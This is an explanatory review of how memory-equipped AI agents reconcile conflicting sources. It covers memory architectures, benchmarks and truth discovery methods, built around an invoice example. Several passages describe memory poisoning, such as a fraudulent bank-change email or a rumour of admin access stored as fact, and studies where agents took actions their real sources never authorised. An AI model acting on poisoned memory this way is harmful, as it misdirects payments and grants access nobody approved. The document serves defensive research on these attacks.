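# How AI agents with persistent memory should reconcile conflicting and adversarial sources

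## How agents remember, and what counts as a source

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as email, search or code, over many steps. Many agents also have persistent memory, which lets them store information in one session and retrieve it in later ones. This information comes from users, documents, web pages, tool outputs and other agents. These sources contradict one another, sometimes because one is out of date or mistaken, and sometimes because someone is lying. An agent needs a way to reconcile them, because a false statement it accepts today can affect what it does months later.

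Two lines of research are relevant to this problem. Truth discovery methods estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time, without being given the correct answers. Memory poisoning research examines attacks that cause an agent to store false or harmful content that affects later sessions.

Suppose an assistant pays invoices for a small company and remembers a bank account for each supplier. For Harlow, a printing firm, it has an account ending in 4417, which it took from the signed contract in January and has paid every month since. In September, someone emails in Harlow's name to say that the firm has changed banks and that future payments should go to an account ending in 9023. Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters also send emails like this. If the assistant stores the new number and the email is a fraud, every later payment goes to a stranger. If it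 ignores the email and the change is real, it keeps paying into an account Harlow no longer uses.

### The memory cycle

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the field, divide the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation picks out what may be useful later. Evolution fits it into what the store already holds, which can mean merging duplicates, settling conflicts or discarding entries. Retrieval brings back what bears on the task at hand. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, reduce this to two operations, one before each session and one after it:

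context = ρ(old memory, new request)

new memory = U(old memory, record of the session)

Here ρ stands for whatever search a given system uses, and U for whatever it does when it writes.

When the invoice assistant opens Harlow's email, the text enters the model's context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once. When the session ends, a writer (often another call to a language model) extracts or summarises what seems worth keeping, perhaps the one sentence "Harlow's account ends in 9023", and saves it in the store. In October Harlow sends an invoice, a search over the store returns the sentence, the system places it beside the new request, and the model copies the number into the payment form. By then the email has left the context window, so the model receives only the stored sentence, without the sender's address or any sign that anyone doubted it.

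An agent's memory changes as the agent works, and the results of one session feed into the next. Plain document retrieval has no such loop, because the model searches a fixed library. After the October payment, the writer may well add "Paid Harlow at 9023", and the store then holds two entries that seem to support each other, although both come from the same email.

### Four kinds of store

Mem0 keeps short extracted facts. In the version described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the latest exchange, a running summary and the ten messages before the exchange, then extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar memories, and the model chooses whether to add the fact, update an existing memory, delete a memory that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. Under this scheme, a convincing email could lead the model to delete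 4417.

Mem0 has since dropped the design. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a system that only adds facts, keeping both old and new ones for the search step to rank later. The company found that overwriting sometimes destroyed history, which the new system preserves, but conflicts now stay unresolved until the agent needs the facts. On BEAM, a benchmark of very long conversation histories, the new system scored 64.1 overall at a million tokens (words or pieces of words) but only 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its weakest category at that length.

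A-MEM (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores memories as linked notes. Each note holds the original content, a time, keywords, tags, a description written by the model, a numerical code for similarity search, and links to related notes, but it has no field for who supplied the information. A new note can also prompt the model to rewrite the keywords, tags and description of older ones, so the September email could change how the January note about the contract reads.

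Graphiti builds a graph whose points are entities, such as Harlow, and whose lines are dated facts connecting them. Zep (2026), which develops Graphiti, explains that the system also keeps the raw material, which it calls episodes, unchanged. When a new episode contradicts a fact, Graphiti leaves the old fact in the graph and records when it stopped holding and which episode ended it. The assistant could then look up that 4417 was Harlow's account from January to September. The dates do not show whether the September email should have ended that period.

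Letta's *MemFS* documentation describes memory as a folder of text files, part of which the system loads in full on every turn. The model sees only the names and short descriptions of the other files, and opens one when the task calls for it. The version-control program Git logs every edit, so an earlier account number can be recovered if someone checks the log. Where an error is stored also matters, because the model sees a wrong number in the always-loaded part on every turn.

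### What summarising removes

In all four designs, a language model writes at least some of what is stored, and its summaries often omit the words showing who made a statement and how sure they were. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) fed an unmodified copy of Mem0 the line "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". Mem0 stored that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which omits that the claim was a rumour and adds a date nobody had supplied.

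Kwon sorted faulty memory entries by type of error and found that the share with a lost qualifier depended on the material. In conversations constructed to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 faulty entries had lost a hedge, an attribution or a similar qualifier. In real business email, only 2 of 29 had, and the other 27 contained claims that the entry's writer had got wrong, invented or inferred. The counts are small and a single person labelled the emails, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Even so, for an assistant that relies on business email, a remedy that only preserves qualifiers would miss most of the errors.

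Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested the loss of origin on a larger scale. They wrote 350 pairs of interaction histories. In one history of each pair, the user states something directly; in the other, the same statement comes from a third party, a tool or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. They ran seven sets of instructions for writing memories, five of them adapted from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, on seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some second-hand statements with more authority than their source could give them, for instance as facts about the user. The remaining combination stored no second-hand statements. On average, the models stored 26% of the second-hand statements and gave about two thirds of those too much authority. In about half the cases, models given memories with no trace of their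 origin took an action that the real source did not authorise. The study tested the products' instructions in a shared test bed, so the products themselves may do better or worse.

The rewriting step appears to cause the damage. In Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Mem0 and LangMem turned a tentative remark into a flat assertion in all ten trials, while a store that kept every message word for word never did. Naming the source in the text may not be enough, because models in the same experiments responded far more to how confidently a memory was worded than to its source. Five models, three of them from 2024, had to decide on access requests with a false memory that Alice was an administrator. On four of the five, adding "a user states" to the memory made little or no difference to how often they wrongly granted access. Hedging the claim with "probably" cut wrong grants from 81% to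 zero on two models and to between 24% and 40% on the others.

### Claims and where they come from

A *claim* is a statement, received from a source, that an attribute of a thing has a certain value. In the claim "Harlow's account ends in 9023", the thing is Harlow, the attribute is its account, and the value is 9023. A *source* is whoever or whatever asserts the claim. A *channel* is the route by which the claim reaches the agent. By the end of September, the assistant has heard from six sources about Harlow's account.

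| Source | Channel | Account |
|---|---|---|
| The user, from memory of past payments | Signed-in chat | 4417 |
| The signed contract | Company document archive | 4417 |
| The supplier's website | Web page, undated | 9023 |
| The writer of the September email | Incoming mail from outside the company | 9023 |
| A purchasing agent at the same company | Message between agents | 9023 |
| The assistant's own old notes | Memory store | 4417 |

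The email shows why source and channel need separate names. Its source is whoever typed it. The assistant does not know who that was, because the sender chose the name at the bottom. But the system can observe the channel. The message came from outside through the mail server, whether Harlow's bookkeeper or a thief sent it.

*Provenance* is the recorded origin of a claim, including its source, channel and time. A truthful record for the email would list an unknown author signing as Harlow, external mail, and 14 September. *Lineage* is the chain of stored items that led to a memory. The table shows three sources for each number, but the assistant's old notes repeat the contract, and the purchasing agent got its number from the same September email. Without lineage, the assistant cannot tell this and will count both the contract and the email twice.

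Zep gives three reasons why keeping such records is harder than attaching one label to each fact. A model may draw one fact from several documents, in words that match none of them. Two entries, say "Harlow" and "Harlow Printing Ltd", may turn out to be the same firm, and the merged entry has to keep the history of both. Facts also lapse, and a useful record has to include what ended them. Graphiti therefore links each fact to every episode that produced, confirmed or contradicted it, and combines the links when entries merge. *UNI-MEM* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, 2026) stores with each memory the number of the piece of dialogue it came from, and tracks the memory through later rewrites. It uses this record to train the memory writer, but an auditor could use it too. *SelfMem* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole transcript, with speaker and time, in a read-only table beside the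 compact memory, so that a doubtful entry can be checked against it.

Ordinary software bugs can undo all this. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), an account of putting a memory system into production, describes a merging step that rebuilt each entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped every other field, including the count of observations supporting the entry, which a later step relied on. The developers now run an automatic test that compares total support before and after every merge.

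Recording claims in labelled fields also helps preserve their uncertainty when a model compresses them, though it is still often lost. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote sixty claims in two ways, once with the doubt in brackets after the sentence and once with labelled fields for claim, source, certainty and date, and had a model compress both under a tight word limit. The qualification survived in 30% of the labelled records and 14% of the bracketed ones on one model, and in 56% and 41% on another. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, go further by storing raw evidence, search cues and claims as different types of entry, and only a claim with evidence behind it may serve as a fact.

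### How far one report should move a belief

Provenance tells the assistant where a number came from, but not how much to believe it. The standard tool for that is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form is a single multiplication:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving this report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of receiving it if the claim is false. Suppose 4417 and 9023 are the only candidate accounts, and a source names the correct one 90% of the time, whichever it is. The source then reports 9023 with probability 0.9 if 9023 is correct and 0.1 if 4417 is correct. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the report multiplies the odds that 9023 is correct by 9.

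The assistant's confidence after the report depends on its odds beforehand. If it starts at even odds, 1 to 1, the report raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. But suppliers seldom change banks. If the assistant starts from one chance in a hundred that Harlow has changed banks, its odds are 1 to 99, and the report raises them to 9 to 99, a little over 8%. The source's 90% is consistent with the assistant's 8% because, when changes are rare, most reports of a change from a source that errs one time in ten are wrong. A second report of the same quality raises the odds to 81 to 99, or 45%, and a third to 729 to 99, or 88%.

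Multiplying in this way assumes that the reports are independent, meaning that, given the true account, an error by one source doesn't make an error by another more likely. The purchasing agent's message isn't independent, because the agent copied the email. It would have passed on 9023 whether or not the email was honest, so its message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability should stay at 8%. An assistant that multiplies by 9 again counts the same email twice and reaches 45%.

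The 90% is an assumption, since nobody gives the assistant that number. It fits a careless clerk better than a thief, who writes precisely when the account has not changed. The assistant has six sources, several of which are not independent and one of which may be hostile. It has to decide which claims to store, how strongly to believe each one, and when to ask someone before it pays.

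## Kinds of conflict between a stored belief and a new claim

The assistant has 4417 on file for Harlow, but the September email gives 9023. Four situations could explain this conflict, and each calls for a different response.

Harlow may have changed banks. In that case 4417 was correct until September and is now stale, and the assistant should replace it.

A source may have made a mistake. Perhaps Harlow opened account 9023 to pay its staff, and a new bookkeeper sent the number to customers by accident. In that case, customers should still pay into account 4417. Here the assistant should give more weight to sources that are seldom wrong.

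A source may be lying. If a thief wrote the email, the assistant should reject the number and distrust anything else from the same sender.

Both claims may also be true under different conditions. Harlow might take payment for printing at 4417 and for design work at 9023. The assistant should then keep both claims and record when each applies. If an invoice doesn't show what the work was, the assistant has to ask.

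Logicians distinguish a change in the world from a mistaken belief. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, "belief update" means working out what change in the world led to a new observation, and "belief revision" means deciding which old beliefs to give up so that a new one fits. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) explains that in a revision only the agent's beliefs change, while the world stays the same. The difference matters for past payments. If Harlow changed banks in September, the earlier payments were correct, but if someone misread the contract in January, they all went to the wrong account. Under these definitions, both procedures start by accepting the new information, so neither covers cases where the new claim is a lie.

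The wording of a message may not show which of these situations holds. Suppose the email reads "Our account has changed. Please pay into 9023 from now on." Harlow would write this if it had changed banks, the confused bookkeeper would write it by mistake, and a thief would write it to impersonate Harlow. If all three are equally likely to write it, the likelihood ratio between any two of the explanations is 1, so reading the message doesn't change their relative odds.

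*An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* uses a bird called Tweety to illustrate part of the difficulty. A reasoner believes that Tweety's wing is broken, then sees evidence that it isn't. Either the wing has healed or it was never broken, and the observation alone can't show which. The assistant likewise needs evidence from another source, such as a call to the phone number in the January contract.

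Memory systems that handle one kind of conflict well often handle another badly. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao et al., 2026) simulated long histories for 12 users and tested six systems on three kinds of conflict: true changes, such as a new home; later false statements about fixed facts, such as a birthplace; and preferences that depend on context, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. LangMem answered 50% of the questions about true changes correctly, the best result of the six, but only 19% of those about false statements and 16% of those about context. Mem0 scored 12%, 19% and 77% on the same three kinds. A system could in principle spot a false new birthplace from the attribute alone, because birthplaces never change, but it couldn't spot a false bank account that way, because people do change accounts.

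### Three simple rules

A developer might hope to avoid these distinctions with one fixed rule. *Last-write-wins* replaces the stored claim with the newest one. A *majority vote* adopts the value that most sources give. A *first-value* rule keeps whatever the agent stored first. The assistant's six sources on Harlow split three to three, which gives these results:

| What happened | Correct account | Last-write-wins | Majority vote | First value |
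|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow changed banks | 9023 | Correct | Tie | Pays the old account |
| The bookkeeper made a mistake | 4417 | Pays the staff account | Tie | Correct |
| A thief wrote the email | 4417 | Pays the thief | Tie | Correct |
| Each account serves one kind of work | Both | Loses 4417 | Tie | Ignores 9023 |

Last-write-wins works well when the newest claim is always true. In *TEPA* (2026), it reached 89% accuracy on a test of simple fact updates, level with the paper's own, more complex method. A store that kept every version scored 58%.

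Even then, the system has to recognise that two statements describe the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested retrieval of the current value for 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When the store kept every version, a similarity search put an outdated one first 53% of the time. Overwriting similar entries put the current value first 86% of the time, but this fell to 51% when later statements used short forms of a name. An assistant that fails to match "Harlow" with "Harlow Printing Ltd" would likewise keep 4417 and store 9023 beside it. Sorting the search results by date is an easier fix, and it put the current value first 93% of the time. But the old value stayed in the results, and one of the two models that read them answered less accurately than with the unsorted results.

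A gradual version of last-write-wins has the same weakness against false claims. In *FadeMem* (2026), a new memory that contradicts an old one reduces the old one's strength:

new strength = old strength × exp(−ρ × age gap)

Here ρ sets the strength of the effect. The age gap runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 once the two memories are a set number of days apart. The contract is eight months older than the email, so if the set period is shorter than eight months, an email from a thief would weaken the contract by the full amount.

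Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared last-write-wins with a score that averages a claim's recency, the strength of its verified evidence and its source's track record. If two claims' scores are within 0.05, their system *abstains*, which means it leaves the conflict unresolved and keeps both claims on record. They counted how often each method chose a wrong value when the right one was available. On a synthetic memory benchmark, last-write-wins did this in 23.3% of the cases it decided, and the score in 12.7%. On a set of questions answered from web sources, the figures were 12.2% and 3.9%.

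The scoring system achieved this by deciding far fewer cases. It decided 58% of cases on the synthetic benchmark and 21% of the questions, compared with 97% and 89% for last-write-wins, so it gave fewer correct answers in total. This is often worthwhile for invoices, because an undecided case requires only a phone call, while a wrong decision can lose the whole payment.

A majority vote on Harlow ties, and a thief could break the tie by sending a second email from another address. Honest sources can also mislead a vote, because most of them still give the old number just after a real change, when the update matters most. Requiring agreement before storing a claim has a similar weakness. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that falsehoods still entered a memory shared by several agents, and that whether a claim got in depended more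 on the form of the second source than on whether the claim was true.

Keeping the first value stops the thief, but it also blocks every real change and makes an error in the first entry permanent. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar rule. An agent left a team, its four teammates changed the shared plans, and the agent came back with its old notes restored in full. When nobody had announced the changes, it rejected the outdated information in at most 1% of cases with each of three models. In a second test, an agent that came back with its memory wiped rejected all the outdated information but also lost all the valid information.

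### Changes that nobody announces

The September email explicitly announces a change, but sometimes an agent has to infer one. If the user mentions in August that a larger printer has bought Harlow and taken over its billing, the stored bank account, 4417, may well be out of date, even though nobody has mentioned the account.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built a benchmark of 400 such scenarios. They use the term *implicit conflict* for a later statement that invalidates an earlier belief without negating or correcting it. In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute: a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another: a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The researchers placed both statements in a conversation history of up to 150,000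 tokens, most of it unrelated, and tested each scenario with three queries, 1,200 in all:

- *State resolution*: a direct question about whether the old belief still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- *Premise resistance*: a request that takes the old belief for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- *Implicit policy adaptation*: an ordinary request whose answer depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan for the week.

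The table gives the percentage of correct responses. The first figure in each pair is for scenarios about a single attribute, and the second is for scenarios where the change spreads to another attribute. LightMem and Mem0 are memory systems, and CUPMEM is the researchers' own prototype. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Implicit policy adaptation | Overall |
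|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was the best of the plain models. It usually recognised an outdated belief when asked directly, but it mostly went along with requests that assumed the belief was still true, such as "Pay Harlow's invoice to the usual account".

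Failed retrieval explains only part of LightMem's errors on premise-resistance queries. It retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of these queries and still answered 99% of those incorrectly. The problem began when it stored the information. In 60.5% of cases, the old statement was among the three entries LightMem looked up when the new one arrived, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

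CUPMEM makes this judgement when it stores new information. A language model compares the information with each old memory it might affect and marks that memory as keep, stale, replace or unknown. The search extends to related attributes, so news of a move also prompts a check of memories about commuting. When a query arrives, the agent can base its answer only on memories still marked as active, and an "unknown" mark keeps it from using the old value. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with the largest gains on premise resistance. Ordinary requests remained difficult, with scores of 32% and 43%.

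The design depends on a list of attributes fixed in advance, and it takes a lot of compute to run. Xiong and colleagues tested it with a larger model on some of the scenarios where a change spreads. It scored 80.6%, compared with 58.9% for their own method, but used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as their method.

In every STALE scenario the later statement is true, so a high score is no evidence that a system would handle the September email well. A system built like CUPMEM could mark 4417 as "replace" because of a thief's message, when it should mark it as "unknown".

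### Conflicts with no single answer

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 conflicts that the stored memories cannot settle. In 193 of them, a preference depends on context and the request omits it. In 121, someone keeps taking up and dropping a habit, so the latest record doesn't show what will last. In the other 227, sources disagree and nothing establishes which has authority, such as when an insurer's written policy requires one thing but someone has verbally agreed to an exception.

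Because no single answer is correct, two judge models scored each response from 0 to 4 on five dimensions: noticing the conflict, explaining its cause, matching confidence to the evidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the stored memories. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even with a complete set of memories, the best model averaged below 15 out of 20.

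Every model scored lowest on asking for the missing information. The gap between faithfulness and asking was widest for changing habits, where responses averaged about 3.5 for faithfulness and 0.7 for asking. The models accurately recounted how the person's habits had shifted back and forth, but rarely asked for information that would show whether the current habit would last.

An agent also can't ask about a conflict that its memory has lost. If a memory system keeps one claim and drops the conflicting one, the model may answer confidently from the remaining claim. When memory systems had to extract the same information from conversations, Letta preserved the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-MEM in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. When the complete conflict was preserved, models noticed and explained it about equally well whichever system had stored it, so much of the difference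 between systems arose during storage.

Keeping both claims also lets the agent resolve the conflict later. In *MoM* (2026), two reports placed an object in different locations, and the system could not tell which was right until a later check. A system that recorded both as contested flagged the conflict every time and answered correctly in 97.9% of cases after the check. Graphiti kept both reports as valid in only 10.7% of cases and answered 39.3% correctly after the check. Last-write-wins never recorded a conflict and kept one location, which was right only by chance. The invoice assistant could record 4417 as disputed since 14 September and clear the mark after a phone call.

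Yang and colleagues also tried fixed rules on TANGLE. A majority vote tied in 28% of the context conflicts, and choosing the newest memory or the highest-ranked source forced an answer where the evidence supported none. They then had models choose an action before writing a response: commit, give a conditional answer, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a trial the user can reverse. This made confidence match the evidence better in all three models tested, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall result barely changed. TANGLE contains only unresolvable conflicts, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would ask when the answer was already clear.

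### Whether a capable model needs these distinctions

Some results suggest that a capable model with the full history can work out what happened without a scheme for classifying conflicts. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) found that leading models given the full history scored 100% on plainly worded updates. On 78 questions about changes in more natural conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 92% with the full history, but 77% when it had to rely on its own notes of at most 300 characters. Much of the difficulty on these questions came from maintaining the memory. The choice of model also matters. On the scenarios that Xiong and colleagues adapted from STALE, the best of the simpler methods reached 70% with Gemini 3 Flash and 30% with Qwen3.5-122B.

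Most of the plain models in STALE had the full history, and the best still scored 55.2%. Naming the kind of conflict also improved results in a later experiment on the same benchmark. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 draft answers from retrieved memories, which scored 39.5%. A checking step then marked the facts behind each draft as valid, stale or unknown, and a version that also listed what had changed raised the score to 73.6%. In a separate test of the basic check, replacing the three marks with general labels for agreement and contradiction cut accuracy from 64% to 54%. An agent can't tell from the label "contradicted" whether to correct the answer or ask the user.

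The full version of the check unnecessarily rewrote 80% of responses where there was no conflict, mostly to add a question. A version that only corrected clear errors rewrote 3% and scored 72.3%.

Listing the candidate values and choosing between them in separate steps can help even when the rule for choosing is simple. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026), a model first listed the candidates, and a second step applied an explicit rule to choose between them. With the same retrieved evidence, this raised scores by up to 21 points on facts with version labels, but it did not raise them on LongMemEval, a benchmark of more natural conversations.

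The objection is therefore strongest against a separate component for classifying conflicts, since a good enough model may classify them as it reads. The distinctions themselves are harder to dismiss, because replacing Harlow's number, correcting a bookkeeper and reporting a fraud are different actions, and the model has to choose between them. A more capable model might notice that one letter in the sender's address is wrong. But if a thief has taken over Harlow's real mailbox, the email may be identical to one Harlow would send after an honest change of bank, so the assistant has to check with Harlow through another channel.

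## Estimating how reliable sources are without knowing the truth

To use Bayes' rule, the invoice assistant needs an estimate of each source's reliability. If it had a list of correct account numbers, it could score each source against the list, but then it wouldn't need the sources.

Truth discovery methods estimate how reliable sources are without knowing the truth in advance. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) states the principle they share: a source that often gives true information gets a high reliability, and information that reliable sources support is likely to be true. Because each estimate depends on the other, the methods start with a guess, usually that all sources are equally reliable. They work out the answers from that guess, re-estimate each source's reliability from those answers, and repeat until nothing changes. This can work because sources report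 on many things, so a source's record on other questions is evidence about whether to believe it on this one.

### Five sources and five questions

Suppose five sources, A to E, answer five yes-or-no questions, and the true answer is always yes. A and B are always right, while C, D and E each make three mistakes.

| Source | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Question 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
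| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| E | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The majority gets question 5 wrong, by three votes to two. Now let w be the share of questions on which a source agrees with the current answers, and give each source this weight:

weight = 2w − 1

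A source that agrees with the majority half the time, as a coin would, gets a weight of 0, and one that always agrees gets 1. A and B agree on four questions out of five, so their w is 0.8 and their weight is 0.6. C, D and E agree on three, so their w is 0.6 and their weight is 0.2. On question 5, "yes" now has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and "no" has 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the answer changes to yes. The other four answers stay the same.

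In the next round, A and B agree with every answer and get a weight of 1. C, D and E agree with only two answers in five and get a weight of −0.2, so a "no" from one of them now counts slightly against "no". Voting again changes nothing, so the procedure stops. Using only the sources' answers, it has found the right answers and the true reliabilities, which are 100% for A and B and 40% for C, D and E.

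### The main families of methods

The rule in the example comes from Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, who studied how to combine labels from many paid workers of unknown quality. With L possible answers, their weight is Lw − 1. It approximates the ideal weight for someone who already knows how reliable each source is:

ideal weight = ln((L − 1) × w / (1 − w))

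With two possible answers, this weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so the weighted vote picks the same answer as Bayes' rule if the sources err independently and no answer is more likely beforehand. Li and Yu still prefer the simpler weight for estimated reliabilities, because the logarithm grows without limit as w approaches 1. In the example, A and B would get infinite weight based on five answers each.

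**Dawid and Skene's error-rate model**, from 1979, describes each source in more detail. For every possible true answer k and every possible report l, it has a separate probability that the source reports l when the truth is k. A method called expectation-maximisation fits these probabilities by alternating two steps:

P(true answer is k) ∝ overall frequency of k × product, over the sources, of P(this source's report | k)

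P(source reports l | k) = expected number of questions with answer k on which it reported l / expected number of questions with answer k that it answered

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The counts are "expected" because each question is divided among its possible answers according to their probabilities. For example, a question whose answer is 70% likely to be yes adds 0.7 to the "yes" counts and 0.3 to the "no" counts.

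Separate error rates are useful for questions about change, because a source can give strong evidence of a change but only weak evidence against one, and a single reliability figure would hide this difference. Suppose a supplier directory is slow to update. It shows the new number for 40% of accounts that have changed, and wrongly shows a new number for 1% of those that haven't. A new number in the directory then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.01 = 40 in favour of a change. An old number has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.99, about 0.6, so it is only weak evidence against one.

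With ten possible answers, the model has to estimate 90 quantities per source, and Li and Yu warn that it often overfits small data sets. Expectation-maximisation and Li and Yu's own weighted voting can both settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but far from the best one. Both depend on a reasonable starting guess, which a majority vote usually provides.

**TruthFinder**, from 2008, starts from the chance that every source behind a value is wrong. If each source has a trust score T and they err independently, that chance is the product of their values of 1 − T. Two sources with a T of 0.8 are both wrong 4% of the time, and one source with a T of 0.95 is wrong 5% of the time, so the pair narrowly wins. The method takes logarithms and then repeats three calculations:

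support for a value = −(sum of ln(1 − T) over the sources that give it)

confidence in a value = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × support))

T = average confidence in the values that the source gives

Similar values also add to each other's support. For example, a list of two authors adds support to a list of the same two and a third. The constant γ shrinks the support to allow for sources that are not independent. With γ at 0.1, two sources with a T of 0.8 produce a confidence of only 0.58, so confidence scores are better for ranking values than as probabilities.

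**CRH**, from 2014, treats the problem as one of optimisation. It looks for the set of truths and source weights that makes this total as small as possible:

total = sum, over all things and all sources, of weight × distance between the source's claim and the truth

For account numbers, the distance is 0 if the claim matches the estimated truth and 1 if it doesn't, and the best estimate is the value that wins a weighted vote. For amounts, the distance can be the squared difference, and the best estimate is a weighted average. Each source has one weight for both kinds of claim, so its errors about amounts can lower its weight on account numbers. The weights need a restriction, because setting them all to zero would make the total weighted distance zero. CRH's standard restriction gives each source a weight of −ln(its share of all errors).

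In the five-source example, this small change in the formula affects the result on question 5. A and B each disagree with the majority vote once, and C, D and E each disagree twice, for a total of eight errors. Dividing each source's errors by that total gives A and B a weight of ln 8 and the others a weight of ln 4. "Yes" then gets 2 × ln 8 and "no" gets 3 × ln 4, which is a tie because both equal ln 64. Dividing by the largest error count instead gives C, D and E a weight of 0, so "yes" wins.

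### What the estimates assume

All these methods use agreement as a substitute for known correct answers, which works only under certain conditions. The basic versions assume sources make their errors independently. Suppose C, D and E all err on questions 1, 3 and 5. Each is as accurate as before, but the majority is now wrong on those three questions. A and B therefore appear to be right 40% of the time, and the procedure ends by rating C, D and E as perfect.

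Sources must also do better than chance on average. An answer key that has "no" for every question fits the original table as well as the true one, so the answers alone can't rule it out. With that key, A and B are always wrong, and C, D and E are right 60% of the time. Li and Yu proved that, with independent errors, a majority vote becomes almost certainly right as sources are added if their average accuracy is above chance, and almost certainly wrong if it is below. Some real tasks come close to below-chance accuracy. Li and colleagues cite an information-extraction task in which 62% of the true answers were each found by only one or two of the 18 systems.

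Most methods give each source a single reliability score for everything it reports. The purchasing agent in the invoice example may be very reliable on delivery dates but not on bank details, and a single score would let its record on one affect how much its reports on the other are trusted. Scoring each kind of claim separately avoids this but leaves less evidence for each score.

These estimates only work if each source answers several questions that other sources answer too. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) gives a small example with four sources and the employers of four researchers. One source is right about all four researchers, yet TruthFinder rates all the sources equally and gets only one employer right. Whoever wrote the September email has made only one claim, so their agreement rate could only be 0% or 100%. Some methods, such as CATD, report a range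 for each source's reliability instead of a single figure, and the range is wide for a source with few claims.

Most methods assume that each question has one true value. If Harlow uses one account for printing and another for design, these methods will pick one account and lower the rating of every source that gave the other. The Latent Truth Model allows several true values by estimating how often each source gives false values and how often it leaves out true ones. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models can choose among conflicting values directly, and two of its three data sets have questions with several true answers.

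### No method wins on all data

Waguih and Berti-Équille rebuilt 12 algorithms and compared them with a plain majority vote on five real data sets. The table shows precision, the percentage of each method's accepted values that were true.

| Data | Majority vote | Best algorithm | Worst algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books | 98.0 | MLE, 100 | LTM, 85.5 |
| Flight times and gates | 82.1 | Accu, 91.1 | SimpleLCA, 68.0 |
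| Weather | 63.1 | TruthFinder, 64.4 | AccuSim, 50.8 |
| City populations | 82.1 | AccuNoDep, 85.4 | 2-Estimates, 67.8 |
| Biographies | 70.7 | 2-Estimates, 70.9 | Cosine, 70.4 |

A different algorithm came first on each data set. 2-Estimates was best on biographies and worst on city populations. Accu beat the majority vote by nine points on flights but fell eleven points below it on weather. On average, the best algorithm for each data set beat the majority vote by about three points, but nobody could have known beforehand which algorithm would be best.

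Some of these gains are doubtful. MLE needed the book data in a yes-or-no form, and its scores suggest that this form left no false claims for it to reject. On city populations, the winner's lead amounts to ten of the 301 values in the answer key. The researchers also tuned every algorithm on the book data, and found that those settings weren't the best on other datasets.

To control the conditions, they also generated 9,120 artificial data sets, each with 50 sources and 1,000 questions. When 80% of the sources were always right, nearly every algorithm scored close to 100%. When 80% were always wrong and each question had only a few competing values, most algorithms scored between 10% and 40%, which was worse than guessing. The algorithms did better when each question had more competing values, presumably because the false claims were then spread over many values while the true ones still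 agreed.

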